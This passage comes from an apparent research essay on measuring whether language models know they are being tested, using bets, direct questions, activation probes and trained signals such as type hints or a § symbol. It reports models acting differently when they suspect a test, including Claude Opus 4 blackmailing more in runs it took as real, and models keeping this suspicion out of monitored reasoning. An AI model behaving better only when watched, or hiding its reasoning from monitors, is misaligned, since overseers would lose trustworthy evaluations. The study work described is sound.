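But those experiments avoid the value ratio problem. In Todasco's study, a coin was equally fictional whether a prediction was right or wrong, so any doubt about its value applied equally to gains and losses. When a model bets that it is being tested, it may think the coins are worthless if it wins, because it would then be in a test, but not if it loses. The models in Todasco's study did play for imaginary money when told to maximise it, so a model might value test winnings fully if instructed to, but nobody seems to have measured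 this.

Another difficulty is that researchers usually ask for a probability in one conversation and offer a bet in another. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) averages five probabilities that the model gives in separate conversations with no mention of payoffs, then presents the same decision in several forms. If the threshold is 0.25, the model might decide whether to stake 100 for a net gain of 300, or whether to pay 100 for insurance that pays out 400. Using separate conversations works for a claim about a patient, because the patient is the same in each one. But "this run is a test" is about a different run each time, and a conversation that only asks for a probability may look more like a test than the task the evaluator wants to study. To compare a stated credence with a betting price, the evaluator would have to copy the conversation at one point, then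 ask for a probability in one copy and offer the ticket in another. The copies would also have to be either all tests or all not tests, and the model would have to know that they were the same in this respect.

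## What measurements without bets show

Researchers already measure evaluation awareness without bets by asking a model whether a conversation is a test, examining its internal activity, or training it to give a sign when it suspects a test. An evaluator might use any of these methods to check a betting price. Suppose a model pays 0.10 for a ticket on "this run is a test", and another method puts its credence at 0.90. If that credence is right and the model considers only the current bet, its value ratio must be 1/81. But the check depends on the accuracy of the credence estimate, and researchers did not design most of these methods to produce a probability.

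### Asking the model

An evaluator who waits for a model to mention testing will miss many suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures behind the UK AI Security Institute's finding about Claude Opus 4.6. When asked after a conversation, Opus 4.6 had a detection rate of 45.5%, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it brought up testing unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

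Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement by direct questions in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's group collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They showed the transcripts to nine models and used the same five questions to ask each model which kind a transcript was. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

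These scores are *AUROCs* (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every test above every real conversation gives 1.

*EvalDetectBench* repeats the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, of which 413 are tests. Questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20.

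| Developer | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 |
| Others | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model from each of the three large American companies did best, so models released since then may well do better.

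The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. On transcripts from two sets of practical work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive was to measure a model's performance, but it nearly always said that the task came from a benchmark. Both answers can be true, since a benchmark may consist of realistic jobs. In one transcript, the task was to make a spreadsheet of profits and losses, and the prompt included a warning that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the warning as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 said that real workflows include reviews too. A direct question therefore needs as exact a definition of "test" as a bet does.

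The model in these experiments also judges a finished transcript, often one that another model helped to write. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real transcripts and found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most real-looking. The method therefore partly measures the style of the answers, which a model could not have used as evidence before it wrote them.

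### Why good ranking is not enough

For each transcript, Li and colleagues report P(eval), the share of the chosen questions to which the model answered "evaluation". This share is not the model's credence that it is being tested, since a model that was 60% sure might give that answer to all five questions and get a P(eval) of 1.

AUROC does not reveal such errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives each of 10 tests a 0.95 probability of being a test and each of 90 deployed runs a probability of 0.90. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is badly *calibrated* because its average stated probability is 0.905 when only a tenth of the runs are tests. A calibrated model's stated probabilities match how often runs are tests, so about 30% of the runs to which it gives a probability of 0.3 are tests.

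Calibration also depends on the share of runs that are tests. In the *EvalDetectBench* collection, 55% of the transcripts are tests. If a model that was calibrated there gave a transcript a 0.90 probability of being a test, it should give the same transcript only about 0.45 in a setting where 10% of runs are tests. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings.

Before Needham's paper, the same group looked at calibration directly in an interim report, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (Pimpale, Giles and colleagues, 2025). They tried 162 ways of asking about 198 prompts and transcripts. They put ten of the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times for each item and compared the share of "real" answers with their own ratings of how real the item looked. Single questions were poorly calibrated, and the average over the ten was better. But the ratings came from three people, who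 often disagreed. On the chat items, the correlations between pairs of raters were between 0.38 and 0.60.

Direct questions can still provide a partial check on betting prices. Any distortion that multiplies the odds by the same amount in every run, such as a constant value ratio above 0, leaves the prices in the right order. An evaluator could therefore check whether a model's prices and answers rank the runs the same way. If the rankings differed, at least one of them would be measuring something other than belief. Even matching rankings would not show whether the prices were too high or too low overall.

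### The question as evidence

People rarely ask a chatbot whether it is being tested, so the question is a sign of a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, and Pimpale and colleagues noticed models citing the interview as evidence that they were being tested.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model believes that one run in 1,000 is a test, and that this question comes up in half of all tests but in only one in 1,000 deployed runs. Being asked the question then multiplies the odds of a test by 500, from 1:999 to 500:999, and raises the model's credence from 0.001 to 0.33. If the model honestly answered 0.33, the evaluator would learn little about what it believed before the question.

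When asked, models often mistake real prompts for tests. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of several ways of asking, in which five models answered prompts from Needham's collection and then said whether each prompt was a test. All except GPT-5 Mini called most of the real prompts tests, and DeepSeek R1 did so for roughly 70% to 80% of them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no produced much the same bias. However, a model's two kinds of answer did not always agree about individual prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.16 for gpt-oss-120b.

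A less leading question asks what the user's real motive is, without mentioning tests. A second model then reads the answer for signs that the first suspected an evaluation. Under this method, the five models mistook fewer real prompts for tests, but they also missed more of the tests, and their overall accuracy was no better. In early trials, even this question led models to label about a quarter of the prompts as tests, simply because it asked them to guess a motive.

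Models do not always show this bias. In a comment on the report by Pimpale and colleagues, Fabien Roger described asking Claude Sonnet 4 a similar question about 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool. The model called 94 of them real in all three attempts, and the other six looked as if they might have been tests. A second wording, in which an auditor says that some conversations may be synthetic, produced many more false alarms. One difference is that the second wording suggests tests are common.

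Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because of this problem. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, and the ranking stays the same if the question raises every score by a similar amount. They acknowledge that AUROC does not solve the problem if the question affects ambiguous real transcripts more than obvious tests. They also assume, without having tested it, that models answer honestly. A bet has an advantage here because it gives a model that values the winnings a reason not to understate its suspicion.

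But the offer of a bet is evidence of a test too, and probably stronger evidence than a question. Any user can ask a model whether it is being tested, but only someone who knows the answer can settle a bet on it, usually the developer or an evaluator working with the developer. A model that finds the offer credible has learned that such a person is probably involved. Suppose its credence that it is being tested starts at 0.001, and it expects credible offers in half of all tests and in one deployed run in 100,000. A credible offer then raises its credence to 0.98. If the model doesn't find the offer credible, the bet gives it no reason to be accurate.

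The developer therefore has to offer the bet equally often in tests and in deployment, and the model has to know this. Offering it only in copies of real conversations would not help, because those copies are tests.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can examine them without asking the model anything. As the model processes text, each layer computes *activations*, long lists of numbers that represent the text. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for one feature, such as whether the text looks like a test.

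Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word of each prompt and computed

*v* = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator").

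This list of differences, *v*, points from "test" to "real use". To score a new prompt, they scaled *v* to length 1, multiplied each activation by the matching entry in *v*, and added up the results. A low score means the prompt's activations lie towards the "AI evaluator" side.

They tested whether probes could separate real conversations from questions in a test of honesty, using every layer of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters: two from the Qwen3 family, two from Olmo3, Gemma4-31B and a version of Nemotron. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, although some layers did worse than chance.

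The models rarely mentioned being tested. A second model read 3,000 answers from each of the six models and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe scores also poorly predicted which prompts would lead to such a mention. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. Yet when the researchers added the "test" direction to the models' activations, most of the models they tried mentioned testing more often.

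Nguyen and colleagues had earlier built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B from questions about whether it was being evaluated, with "yes" or "no" answers. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on short descriptions of tests and deployment. Prompt length alone reached 0.58, so the probe was not just detecting long prompts. To classify new prompts, they chose the cutoff that maximized the share of tests correctly identified plus the share of real prompts correctly identified. With this cutoff, the probe classified 94% of the prompts in one set of safety tests as tests, but only 37% in another. It also tended to misclassify real users' mathematics questions as tests.

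A probe score has no natural unit, so it isn't a credence, and a score of 4 doesn't mean the model is twice as sure as it is at a score of 2. A researcher can convert scores into probabilities by checking how often runs with each score turn out to be tests. But this gives the probability that an observer should assign to the run being a test after seeing the activations, and the model's own belief may be different. For example, a model's activations could encode that a prompt is a multiple-choice question without the model drawing any conclusion about who is asking.

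Other changes can also move an internal score. In Kaplan's experiments, training a model on correct medical advice shifted the score of a power-seeking probe about twice as far as then making the advice harmful did. Training on the correct advice did not make the model's behaviour worse.

Researchers can calculate how likely a model is to write "The user might be testing" as its next sentence. In Kimi K2.5, this probability is higher on test prompts than on real ones, even before the model starts to reason. But it may differ from the model's confidence that it is being tested, because a model that was sure of this might still be unlikely to write that particular sentence.

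*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to translate activations into ordinary English. One copy of the model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations included suspicions of being tested that the model had not expressed. The descriptions also sometimes contained false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentioned.

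Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they cannot check these readings against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They instead checked that the readings changed as expected. Suspicion appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often after they rewrote a test to be more realistic. An evaluator could check betting prices the same way. If the price of a ticket on "this run is a test" did not fall when a test became more realistic, the price would be hard to defend as a measure of belief.

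### Teaching a model to give a signal

Another approach is to train a model to behave in a harmless but visible way when it thinks it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues describe how Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write *type hints* in tests but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds.

Researchers taught a simple version of their model to write type hints during tests, using only documents stating that evaluators prefer professional code with type hints and ordinary users prefer simple code. They then gave the model programming problems, told it whether it was being tested or used, and counted the answers with type hints.

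| | Told it is being tested | Told it is deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | about 12% | about 12% |
| After the training, reasoning first | about 70% | about 12% |
| After the training, answering at once | about 25% | about 11% |

The model used more type hints in tests than in deployment, whether it reasoned first or had to answer immediately. When it reasoned first, it mentioned the test in nearly all of the additional answers with type hints. When it had to answer immediately, it almost never mentioned the test.

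A model's choice between two ways of writing code is the nearest thing to a bet with little at stake, when the better choice depends on whether the run is a test. Nobody has to offer the model a bet or settle one, so the measurement gives the model no added cue that it is being tested.

The odds of this bet are unknown, however. Suppose the model has a credence *c* that it is in a test. Pleasing an evaluator with type hints is worth *g* to it, and pleasing a user with simple code is worth *h*. It should add type hints if

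*c* × *g* > (1 − *c*) × *h*.

If *g* and *h* are equal, the model should write type hints whenever its credence that it is being tested is above 0.5. If pleasing an evaluator matters four times as much to it, so that *g* is four times *h*, a credence above 0.2 is enough. The ratio of *g* to *h* works like the value ratio in an ordinary bet, but the researchers did not measure it. A type hint therefore shows at most that the model's credence is above some unknown threshold. The 70% in the table is a share of answers, not the model's credence that it was being tested.

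The method also assumes that the model adds type hints because it believes it is being tested. The model may instead have learned to associate them with certain words in the prompt, and small changes in wording did have a large effect on the results. Finally, the training changes the model, so an evaluator who wants to know what the original model believes has to assume that learning about type hints did not change its other beliefs about testing.

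In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams had two such models redo parts of their reasoning until a monitor found no mention of testing. The larger model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like runs than in deployment-like ones, and the gap was 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. A model can therefore still behave differently in tests after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning.

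Donnelly and colleagues wanted a signal that would work outside programming. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents about an invented family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When told that it belonged to this family, the model added § to almost all of its answers to two sets of exam-style questions and to 15% of its answers to real users' prompts.

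The model printed the symbol in only 5% of its answers to one set of harmful requests, although these were also tests. When the instructions added that it was being evaluated, the rate rose to 94%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated brought the rate below 1% on every set of questions tested. Telling it that it was deployed made much less difference, and on one set of exam questions it still printed the symbol 98% of the time. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the model did not treat being deployed and being evaluated as contradictory, because a deployed model can also be evaluated. For the same reason, the prices of tickets on "this run is deployment" and "this run is a test" might not add up to 1.

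The symbol let them check the internal methods against something closer to a known answer. They tried ten probes and two other ways of reading activations to predict in advance whether the model would print the symbol. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 on four sets of prompts, and the best method overall had 0.72. On one of the four sets, even the best method was close to chance. These methods are therefore not yet reliable enough to use for checking whether a betting price is right. The comparison is also valid only if the symbol expresses a belief, which is doubtful for tasks in which the model worked as an agent, because it rarely printed the symbol there even when told that it was being evaluated.

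### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 6% of the runs in which it said it was being tested, and in more than half of those in which it said the situation was real. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because a less believable version of the scenario might have made the model both more suspicious and less inclined to blackmail.

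Studies from 2026, several of them summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, give mixed evidence on how mentioning a test relates to safer behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention a test often behave more safely. Knecht and colleagues added mentions of a test to the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models trained on information about how evaluations work can score as safer without mentioning evaluation.

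Kaplan asked Qwen3.5-9B questions about whether it would seek more resources or power than its task required. When the prompt began with 100 examples of correct medical advice, the model mentioned being tested in 39% of its reasoning. With 100 examples of harmful advice, it did so in 75%, but the share of answers in which it declined the extra power changed by less than one percentage point. The harmful examples could have worsened the model's behaviour and hidden an improvement caused by its suspicion, so this result does not rule out an effect of suspicion on behaviour. But it does show that stated awareness can rise substantially without a visible change in behaviour.

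*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A betting price would at best measure recognition. A model might pay 0.95 for the ticket and still behave exactly as it would have in deployment.

The kind of test the model suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines how Qwen3-32B responded to a set of risky requests. The model complied between 24 and 46 percentage points more often in runs where it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than in runs where it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries.

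A single ticket on "this run is a test" would not show which kind of test a model thinks it is in. Suppose one model gives a credence of 0.5 to being in a test of ability and 0.1 to being in a test of safety, and another model has these the other way round. Both should pay 0.6 for the ticket if they bet by expected value and value their winnings equally in every run, yet the first might comply with a harmful request that the second would refuse. An evaluator could tell them apart by selling a separate ticket for each kind of test.
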